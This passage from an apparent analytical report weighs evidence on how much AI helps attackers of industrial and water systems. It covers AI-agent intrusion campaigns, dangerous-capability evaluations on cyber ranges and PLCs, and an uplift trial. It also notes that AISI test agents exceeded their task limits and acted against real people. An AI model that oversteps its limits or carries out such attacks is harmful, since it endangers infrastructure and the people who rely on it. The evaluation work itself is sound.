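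CBINEWS published its article two days before the advisory, so it could not have taken the new warning into account. According to Greig, the advisory appears to show that the same campaign extends beyond water utilities. That is possible, but the agencies call the Siemens activity only "one subset of the wider threat landscape". The official notices about the water attacks don't mention AI either.

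A lack of evidence is not strong evidence that the attackers did without AI, since using it to read manuals or plan leaves no trace at the waterworks. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that the attackers did or didn't use AI, and assumes that AI use would have come to light by now in 10 percent of cases. After hearing of no such evidence, the analyst should put the probability of AI use at:

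(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 percent

The lack of reported AI use has barely changed the estimate. If AI use became known in 90 percent of the cases where it occurred, the same lack of reports would lower the estimate to about 9 percent.

The attackers used methods so simple that they would likely have achieved the same result without AI, even if they did use it to save time. An analyst who counts these attacks as harm caused by AI would overestimate the risk AI adds and underestimate the risk that exists without it.

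Even less evidence is available about the British case. According to LevelBlue's *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat*, the authorities have published no forensic evidence about the attackers' methods. The official statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive doesn't mention AI, and nobody outside the investigation can say whether AI had any role in the shutdown.

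### The agents that scanned energy companies

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described a campaign in which AI agents did much of the work of breaking into an Asian government's systems. Dream did not name the government, but Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that Taiwan was the target. Over about four days in early July, up to eight agents at a time carried out 12 waves of attacks. They broke into 85 staff accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

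Several news reports added that the agents had also breached energy companies. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* says they went on to "hit" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecurityBrief Asia says the campaign "moved into" these organisations, and CBINEWS lists the same organisations among the victims of successful break-ins.

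Dream's own description is milder. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as writing that the attacker expanded the operation to these organisations, "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Scanning checks a company's systems for possible ways in, which is a step short of breaking in. Dream gives no account of the attacker getting into an energy company's systems or trying to reach plant controls.

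Most scans don't lead to a breach. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes another attacker whose AI agent scanned about 460 targets and breached three organisations, or 0.7 percent. At that rate, an attacker who scanned seven companies would have about a one in twenty chance of breaching any of them. The rate could be quite different for Taiwanese energy companies, but the example shows why a company that was scanned shouldn't be counted as breached.

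Reports also exaggerated how independently the agents worked. Headlines called the attack fully autonomous, but Dream called it "near-autonomous" and stressed that such a system needs a lot of careful adjustment. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. It also quotes a security executive who thought that people had chosen the initial targets and objectives.

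The evidence that the attackers used AI is strong, because Dream found nearly 1,400 of their working files in an online archive. The details of what the agents achieved are less certain. Cardiet (2026), in *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots*, points out that the counts come from the agents' own reports, although Dream checked at least one count itself. The ministry confirmed that an intrusion took place, but this doesn't verify every number in the files.

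The agents got in through familiar weaknesses, such as predictable passwords and services that didn't check who was using them. They also searched for unknown software flaws, but an expert quoted by TechRadar says they found nothing that worked against the live systems. So a skilled team could probably have achieved the same result without AI, though the ministry believes such a team would have struggled to match the agents' speed, low cost and scale.

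Cardiet tests the claim about speed by comparing five hand-picked intrusions. A criminal gang that used no AI took under 17 hours from first access to launching its attack, while the agents in Taiwan took about four days. The fastest was a person with AI assistance, who reached an early milestone in eight minutes. These times can't show whether AI speeds attackers up or slows them down, because the attackers had different goals and the times were measured to different points in the attacks. Cardiet reasonably concludes that the time depended more on how clearly someone had defined the objective.

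For the risk formula, hours of skilled human work per attempt may be a more useful measure than elapsed time, because those hours limit how many attempts a group can make. If one person can start a four-day operation and mostly leave it running, that person can run several at once, whereas a gang that spends 17 hours at the keyboard can't. Nobody has published the hours of skilled work per attempt for any of these cases.

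### ZionSiphon

ZionSiphon is a malicious program whose author apparently wanted to raise chlorine levels in water from Israeli desalination plants. The security company Darktrace published an analysis of it on 16 April 2026. In *ZionSiphon*, Sivesind (2026) took the program as a sign that the shift from digital disruption to physical destruction was accelerating. Darktrace called the program unfinished, according to SecurityWeek, but saw it as part of a growing trend of attackers experimenting with operational technology (OT).

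Other analysts soon concluded that ZionSiphon could not harm a water plant, because an error prevents the program from starting its sabotage. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* calls the program a poor attempt at generating OT malware with a language model, and explains that fixing the error would not help because the rest of the code is also broken. Dragos estimates that a working version would take months more work, probably including a break-in at the intended plant to learn how it operates.

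The case for AI involvement rests mostly on the names of the software and files that the program looks for. These are supposedly what a desalination plant would have, but Dragos found the names fictional and thinks a language model guessed them. Nozomi Networks reached much the same view in a separate analysis, *ZionSiphon*, and suspects that the program is a mock-up. It adds that pump sizes and other safeguards at a real plant would limit the harm even from a working version.

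DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) interprets some of the same names as signs of a structured understanding of water treatment. The other two analyses are more convincing here, because language models often produce names that sound right but match nothing real. A person who knew little about water plants could also have made them up. DomainTools considers AI assistance plausible but "not determinative", which seems a fair summary of the evidence.

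If AI did help, it may have allowed someone without industrial knowledge to write a program that looked dangerous. DomainTools suggests that looking dangerous could have been part of the purpose, since the code contains anti-Israeli messages, including one about poisoning residents of Tel Aviv and Haifa. ZionSiphon had some success as propaganda, because it attracted wide coverage even though it affected no plants.

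Dragos and Nozomi Networks sell protection against attacks on OT, so they had a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat. They dismissed it, which makes their assessment more believable. But the program had been circulating since 2025, according to DomainTools, and its failings reflect its author and the AI tools of that time. We can infer little from them about what a more careful attacker could produce with the models of late 2026.

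### How AI use comes to light

Outsiders usually learn that attackers used AI because the attackers were careless or because an AI company noticed the misuse on its own service. The Monterrey and Taiwan cases became known because researchers found the attackers' files, and the attacker who scanned 460 targets leaked sensitive files by accident. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude against about 30 targets, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

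A careful attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no logs with an AI company and can avoid leaving files where researchers will find them. There are therefore almost certainly more cases than the known ones, but nobody knows how many more.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Attackers who leave their files on an open server may be less competent than average in other ways, so their failures could make AI look less dangerous than it is. On the other hand, their files record every step the AI took, while an ordinary investigation mostly finds what happened on the victim's computers. The files don't include the decisions people made away from the keyboard, so AI's contribution is easier to see than theirs.

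The desire for publicity, however, encourages exaggeration of AI's role. An attack that used AI makes a better headline than one that used a default password, and a security company gets more attention for reporting the first attack of a new kind than another ordinary one. Dragos, Dream and Anthropic each described their case as a first of some sort. The companies' technical accounts were mostly careful, but several of their qualifications were missing from the headlines. "Scanning" was reported as a breach, "near-autonomous" as fully autonomous, and a warning about Siemens controllers as an explanation for attacks on Rockwell ones.

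Undetected cases make attackers' use of AI look rarer than it is, while headlines exaggerate how much AI changed the outcome. These errors don't cancel out, because how often attackers use AI and how much it helps them are separate parts of an estimate.

Evidence that an attacker used AI will also become less informative as AI becomes an ordinary programming tool. Once most attackers write their scripts with AI, analysts will learn about as little from finding AI-written code as from finding that the attacker used a search engine. The number of "AI attacks" could then rise steeply even if attackers caused no more harm than before. To detect a real change, analysts would need to compare how often attackers of similar skill reach plant controls, how much work it takes them and what they do there. The public record doesn't yet contain enough cases for that comparison.

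## Judging tests of AI models on industrial systems

Nobody can rerun the Monterrey break-in with the AI removed, but researchers can repeat a laboratory test many times, change one thing at a time and record every step. Laboratory tests are less realistic, though, because a laboratory is usually an easier target than a working plant. Most tests also measure how often an AI model succeeds rather than how much it adds to what an attacker could do without it.

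### Five kinds of test

The table lists the kinds of test in rising order of relevance to uplift.

| Test | What happens | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A model answers questions about control equipment | Whether it can act on what it knows |
| Planning on paper | A model works out an attack from a description of the target | Whether the plan would work |
| Simulated network | A model attacks a copy of an organisation's computers | Whether defenders would have stopped it |
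| Real devices in a laboratory | A model tries to take over or misuse a real controller | Whether it would get that far in a working plant |
| Trial with people | People attempt the same tasks with or without AI | Whether anyone would want to attack, and how often |

Some tests mix these kinds. *CritBench* (2026) gave five models 81 tasks on digital electrical substations. Some tasks only required interpreting messages between devices, while others required interacting with a running system. Tasks that involved changing the physical process were among the hardest, so a model could get a respectable average score without being able to cause a power cut.

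The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, first used short hacking puzzles and later built simulated networks. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and poorly represented the monitoring real defenders use.

### The Frenos study of attack plans

In October 2026 Frenos, which tests industrial systems for weaknesses, published a study of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on such systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which were attempts at a complete plan. The models received information about a target and had to work out how to reach a given objective.

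| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three models | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos counted as frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Nobody carried out the plans, so "successful" can only mean that a plan met Frenos's criteria. Sabin doesn't explain what these were or who applied them. It is much easier to write a plan that mentions every necessary step than one that works at a real plant. If a plan had ten steps and each had a 90 percent chance of working, the plan would work only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

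The ranking is also odd, because the models that Frenos classed as frontier did far worse than the top three and no better than an open-weight model. Their safeguards may have made them refuse some requests, or Frenos may have defined "frontier" in an unusual way. Outsiders can't check either explanation because Frenos did not name the models.

Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the percentages, if Frenos graded every model the same way. If it divided the 2,520 attempts equally, each model made 252, and chance could shift a score near 35 percent by about 6 points either way. The difference between 36.2 and 31.9 percent may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the two open-weight models is far too large for that. The stronger open-weight model matters most for policy because nobody can withdraw it now that it has been released.

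Frenos sells security services to the same operators that its study alarms, which is a reason to see the grading criteria before relying on the 90 percent figure. The study also had no human comparison group. A control engineer given the same information might have written a good plan just as often, in which case the AI would only save the engineer time. A novice might gain a great deal. Both would first have to collect the information that Frenos supplied. Sandworm spent months collecting such information before the 2015 power cut in Ukraine.

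### AISI's simulated networks

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through a chain of steps without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which the model has to reach through office computers.

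Early scores on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, were low. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers models released up to February 2026. The best of them averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and none got past the third. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a separate range, but it failed Cooling Tower.

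That failure revealed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the office part of the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower within weeks:

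| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The last row comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the result shows that a model could complete the range but not how reliably.

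The newest models appear to have no public Cooling Tower scores, but their results on office networks suggest that the steps that stopped earlier models are no longer much of an obstacle. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route.

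AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). That result makes a true success rate below 78 percent unlikely (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

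Zero Energy simulates the office and research network of a fictional company, not a power plant as its name might suggest. The models' goal was to take control of the research computers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, about three times the figure in Constantin's headline, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

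AISI listed many caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to alerts, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected computers without first breaking into the outer ones.

Even with these caveats, the results are strong evidence that AI can now take over a reasonably well-protected office network for a few hundred dollars. Taking over the office network alone is Level 1 on the scale of harm. This ability matters most for attacks on large utilities, and much less for attacks on a small waterworks whose controller is connected directly to the internet.

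### Adapting an attack to a different controller

Around 1 September 2026, several news outlets covered a test in which AI helped attack a controller. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, linked the test to programmable logic controllers (PLCs) used by water utilities. Forescout, which ran the test, doesn't describe the controller as water equipment in its own account and mentions the July attacks on water utilities only as background.

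Forescout already had a working attack on one PLC that exploited a known software flaw. It tested whether AI could adapt the attack to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer, so that an outsider could run programs on the device. It used two generally available versions of Claude, neither of which was at the frontier, and the one that completed the task dated from February 2026.

Claude succeeded, but with a lot of help. The researchers gave it the original attack, a copy of the second controller's software and the device itself. They steered it away from dead ends, supplied technical details on request, and eventually told it where in the software to look. They also had to switch to the stronger of the two models partway through.

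The failures are as informative as the success. Claude first found a different flaw from the one the researchers meant, possibly a previously unknown one. An early session produced an attack that didn't work, and several others ran out of working memory before finding the problem. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. When the researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack, Claude permanently destroyed the controller.

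Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the main job without AI, faster, more cheaply and without losing the device. AI may therefore have slowed this expert down on this task. A novice could hardly have given Claude the help it needed, so the test is not evidence that novices can now do such work.

Forescout worries that a model that needed less help than Claude did could work on many kinds of controller at once. Once Claude had solved the hard part, it produced two working variants in 12 minutes. The forecast is reasonable, but the test didn't measure work on that scale.

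### From access to a physical effect

Forescout's test covered getting control of a device. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) started later in an attack, when the AI can already reach the controller over the network, and measured whether it could change the physical process being controlled. The test connected four commercial PLCs to computer simulations of four processes, such as filling a tank or heating a liquid. Each of five models got three tries at every combination of PLC and process, for 240 runs in all. To succeed, a model had to hold the process in a specified abnormal state for 30 seconds.

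| Stage reached | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read data from the controller | 142 | 59% |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 | 57% |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 | 48% |
| Held the specified state for 30 seconds | 75 | 31% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the next best model succeeded in 15. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, but succeeded in all three tries with only 9 of them.

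Most of the failed runs ended in one of two ways. In 98 of them, the model failed to read anything from the controller. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but couldn't keep the process in the intended state, because the controller kept correcting the process or its protective logic was triggered. Even with write access to a controller, the models failed to reach the goal almost half the time, which supports the distinction between access and harm.

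The laboratory conditions made the models' task easier in some ways. The models received a description of the process and live readings from it, and no operator was monitoring it. The goals were also modest. One was to keep a tank more than 85 percent full, which might not spill any water in a real plant. Zhou and colleagues state that they did not test damage to equipment, effects across a whole plant or how operators would respond.

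The researchers also confirmed in advance that someone who knew the set-up could reach every goal. An insider's success rate was therefore close to 100 percent, and AI could hardly have raised it. Nobody tested how often a novice would have succeeded without AI, so there is no baseline rate to divide the 31 percent by.

Booz Allen, a US consulting company, reported more dramatic results in October. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated OT laboratory and moved physical equipment. In one case they went from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The perfect score may mean that the scenarios were too easy to show where the models fail. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells cybersecurity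 services. But the results agree with *PLCBench* on the main point, that current models can sometimes use access to move real or simulated equipment without an expert guiding them.

### A trial with 157 people

To estimate uplift directly, researchers have to compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. The research organisation RAND did this for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI. All 157 then tried three simulated attacks on ordinary, non-industrial computer systems.

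AI made little clear difference to whether people completed an attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Among those who completed an attack, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and the technical group was 1.4 times as fast. Given the number of participants, most of these differences were too small to rule out chance.

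An uplift that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If AI raised novices' completion rate from 40 to 58 percent, a trial would need about 120 novices with AI and 120 without to have a good chance of detecting it. RAND's trial had 157 people across all skill levels.

The novices' gains came mostly on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave the novices basic skills, or the motivation to continue. If the same holds for industrial targets, AI might increase the number of people who try an attack more than it increases their chance of finishing one.

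The trial is already out of date in one important respect. Participants with AI used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as assistants, and half of them had requests refused. About three months after the trial ended, a model completed The Last Ones alone for the first time. A novice who can hand the whole job to a model no longer needs to understand its advice. As models do more of the work, the novice's success rate approaches that of the AI itself, provided the novice can get access to a capable model without effective safeguards.

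### What carries over to a working plant

In a laboratory a model can usually fail as often as it likes. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure the defenders notice and lock the attacker out with probability d. If attempts are independent, the chance of eventual success is:

P = p / (p + d × (1 − p))

For p = 0.3, the rate of the newer Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, the results depend heavily on the defenders:

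| Chance that a failure gets the attacker locked out | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

So a test without defenders exaggerates the danger to a plant where someone watches the network, but it may exaggerate the danger much less for a small utility, where nobody does. Such a utility's main defence may be to take manual control after an attack, as Braham did in July, and none of these tests included that.

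Unfamiliar equipment slowed the models down, but unevenly. In *PLCBench* they read data from two of the four controllers in 118 of 120 runs, and from the other two in 24 of 120. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four makes with a single common interface, the models changed a relevant value in every run. An unusual controller may therefore protect a plant from weaker models, but GPT-5.5 read data in 16 of its 24 runs on the two difficult ones. Zhou and colleagues sensibly regard unfamiliarity as a temporary obstacle.

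Laboratory equipment is also simpler than a real plant in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. Zero Energy, for example, had none of the outdated systems found in most real networks. A working plant may have undocumented repairs, broken sensors and several generations of equipment, which would confuse a model that relied on manuals. It may also have weaker passwords than a test designer would think to include.

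Mistakes also have different consequences outside the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues restored the controller and the simulated process after every run. Forescout could not restore its controller after Claude destroyed it, and an attacker who made that mistake in a plant would have lost access and probably alerted the operators. That would be a failure for an attacker who wants precise control, as Stuxnet's designers did, but might satisfy one who only wants to cause damage. AI that makes such mistakes could therefore make precise sabotage less likely to succeed and accidental damage more likely. A score that counts only completed objectives would not include the accidental damage.

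The lack of human comparison groups is the biggest obstacle to using these scores in a risk model. Testers often estimate how long an expert would need instead, but the estimates are rough. AISI put the human time for The Last Ones at 14 hours in one publication and 20 in another. Its figures for shorter tasks are better grounded, because it timed human experts on more than a third of them. But expert times don't show how a novice would do, and AI probably matters most for novices.

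### Larger budgets and better tools

Most of the objections so far suggest that tests overstate the danger, but low scores can also understate it, because testers rarely get a model to perform as well as it can. Thomas, the technology chief of Frenos, told Sabin that the company's researchers used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models and that a better one could have raised the scores.

Models also do better with more computation, which takes no skill to provide. On AISI's ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. More detailed readings from the process also helped in *PLCBench*. Models that received them reached the goal in 64 percent of the runs in which they had changed a relevant value, compared with 44 percent when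 the readings were less detailed.

New models have raised scores even faster than larger budgets have. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. A test of last winter's models is therefore weak evidence about what attackers can do now.

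Attackers may soon be able to run such models without a company's permission. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would reach its level by about the end of 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because no open-weight model had yet matched the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April when it took its measurements.

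Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $1.19 but made less progress.

These points justify treating a low score as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, at least for work on computers. Success in a simulation still isn't equivalent to success in a real attack. A larger budget allows more attempts, but they are less useful when a failed attempt can alert the defenders, and a larger budget doesn't remove a plant's physical limits.

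### A trial that would measure uplift

A useful trial would combine RAND's random assignment with the real controllers used in *PLCBench*, and add defenders. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

The organisers would recruit three groups: novices, people with experience of attacking office networks, and control engineers. They would assign people at random within each group, because an average over all three could hide a large effect on one.

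The test would compare three groups of participants: one with only web search and ordinary software, one that also has current AI models with safeguards, and one that also has current AI models without safeguards. Other runs would use AI alone, to show whether the human contributes anything. Everyone would have the same amount of time and the same information about the target.

Each participant would attack a copy of a small water plant, with real PLCs, simulated water, and the pump limits and relief valves of a real plant. Some copies would have the weaknesses of older systems, and others would be well protected. The test would need several makes of controller because results in *PLCBench* varied so much between them.

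Operators would run and defend the plant during the trial, and could disconnect the attacker or switch to manual operation. They would not know which participants had AI. Some plants would have a full security team, and others just two busy employees who check the screen twice a day.

Before the trial, the organisers would define success as a physical effect of a stated size, such as half the simulated town losing pressure for an hour. They would also record how far each participant got, how many hours it took, whether the defenders noticed, and any unintended damage.

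A trial would need more participants if the target were harder to attack. If AI doubled the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, a trial with about 80 people using AI and 80 working without it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an increase from 5 to 10 percent with the same probability would take about 430 people in each group. At a well-defended plant, where almost everyone fails, a trial of affordable size could measure only progress through the earlier stages. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend measuring the steps that hold attackers up, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

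The organisers would also have to keep the trial away from real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August 2026, after AI agents with internet access exceeded the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it resumed most testing around the end of September, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. A trial with industrial controllers would need at least those precautions. The organisers could publish success rates without revealing the methods participants used.

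Such a trial would estimate p₁/p₀, the uplift in the chance of success, for each kind of attacker and plant. The hours spent per attempt would give some idea of how many more attempts the same people could make. The trial could not measure how many people would want to attack a town's water supply, because its participants would be volunteers who had agreed to try.

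## Calculating the added risk

Nobody has measured how much AI adds to the yearly harm from attacks on infrastructure, so any figure has to combine incomplete data with judgement. SaferAI, which published the guide by Murray and colleagues that supplied the risk formula, tried to estimate the formula's values in a companion paper in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, including two on electricity companies.

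SaferAI expected its first results to be rough and published them anyway, citing nuclear power as a precedent. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, its plain-language account of the project, US regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents in 1975. Critics attacked the study, and the regulator rejected part of it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 developed from such faults. A model can therefore rank causes usefully even when its total is wrong. The precedent is weaker for cyberattacks, though, because attackers and defenders, unlike reactor equipment, change their behaviour in response to each other.

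### From a scenario to a figure

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into the factors of the risk formula, and split the chance of success into the stages an attacker has to complete.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers have no useful AI.
4. Choose tests of AI models that indicate how much AI could help with each factor.
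5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given test score.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation, which gives a range for the yearly harm.

The scenario that Murray and colleagues document most fully involves gangs of about ten people who extort money from companies with 75 to 250 employees. The best estimates for the baseline are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

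10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each input depends on further assumptions. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from larger operators. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs and that 40 percent of those gangs attacked companies of this size. They then assumed that 40 percent of the gangs attacking such companies both stole and locked data, and that 29 percent of those got in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs. Other plausible assumptions gave counts of 1 and 40. They calculated the number of attempts in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and settled on 200 because they trusted the lowest figure most.

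The 6.4 percent is the product of the chances of success at nine stages, for which the best estimates range from 50 to 90 percent. If AI multiplied each of these chances by 1.1, the chance of completing all nine stages would rise by a factor of 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. Modest help at every stage can therefore increase an attack's chance of success as much as a breakthrough at one stage.

For the fourth step, Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay researchers to report them. Some of the tasks are only loosely related to the factors they are used to estimate. For example, Murray and colleagues use Cybench to estimate the size of ransom payments, although they doubt that either benchmark is very relevant to payment size. Neither benchmark tests AI models on industrial controllers.

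### Asking experts

No data connect a benchmark score to the number of successful attacks, so the fifth step relies on expert opinion. Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again in private. This lets them change their minds without having to follow the most confident speaker.

Experts typically estimated the chance that a given attacker would complete a given stage with an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert made 50 of these estimates per round. Between rounds, people with a strong record in forecasting led an online discussion. Murray and colleagues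 approached 43 experts, and nine took part. This one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. They also disagreed more about quantities when the imagined AI could solve harder tasks. Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

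The experts' written reasons are in some ways more useful than their estimates. Some thought that AI would not create many new ransomware gangs, because the hardest part of entering the business isn't technical. One large operation demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners, and victims pay more readily when they recognise a gang's name. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code. Neither barrier would stop politically motivated hackers from attacking a waterworks, because they don't need a ransom or a reputation for honouring deals. An estimate of how many criminals AI would add is therefore a poor guide to how many political hackers it would add.

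### Letting AI play the experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the panel with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in five roles, such as a network defender and a malware analyst. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Both humans and AI estimated the ransomware scenario, which gives some idea of how well using AI estimates works. The AI's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compounded because the risk model multiplies the factors together, and the human estimates of how much AI raises the total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the AI's.

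Changing who answers can change the result by a factor of ten, even with the same scenario and formula. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the AI-based totals may be systematically too low. Nobody has compared either set of estimates with real incidents, so it is also possible that the nine humans' estimates were too high. The estimates from the AI's five roles varied less than the humans' did, but that is little reason to trust them more, because one model played all five roles and its answers aren't independent.

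### Combining the answers by simulation

If each factor has a range, multiplying all the lowest values together and then all the highest gives limits too wide to be useful. For four independent factors, the chance that all of them fall in the top 5 percent of their ranges is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000.

A Monte Carlo simulation solves this problem with repeated random draws. The computer picks one value for each factor, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones, and multiplies them to get one possible figure for the yearly harm. It repeats this many times; Murray and colleagues used 100,000 draws for the ransomware scenario. Sorting the results shows what share lies above or below any amount.

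The simulation also has to account for factors that move together. An expert who thinks AI will bring in many new attackers may also expect them to succeed more often. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert, which preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism. Otherwise they treat the factors as independent. But a rise in successful attacks could attract more attackers, so the true range is probably wider than the calculated one.

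With the AI-simulated experts, the ransomware scenario gave these results:

| AI available to attackers | 5% of results fall below | Most likely value | 5% of results exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of autumn 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Models that solve every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the 2025 models, the upper limit is about 200 times the lower one. The most likely value of $103 million isn't comparable with the $102 million calculated for the baseline, because the first is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. The two figures are almost the same, but that doesn't show that AI added nothing. Murray and colleagues compare averages, which a few very large results can pull far above the peak. An analyst has to use the same measure on both sides of a comparison, because mismatched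 measures can hide an uplift or falsely suggest one.

### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected yearly harm was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without AI, and significantly higher still with an imagined AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. The 2025 models gave the largest uplift to amateurs who use deceptive emails to redirect company payments.

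The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the harm. This reduction is partly a side effect of the method. The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes. They reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is plausible, and Claude may have slowed an expert down in Forescout's controller test.

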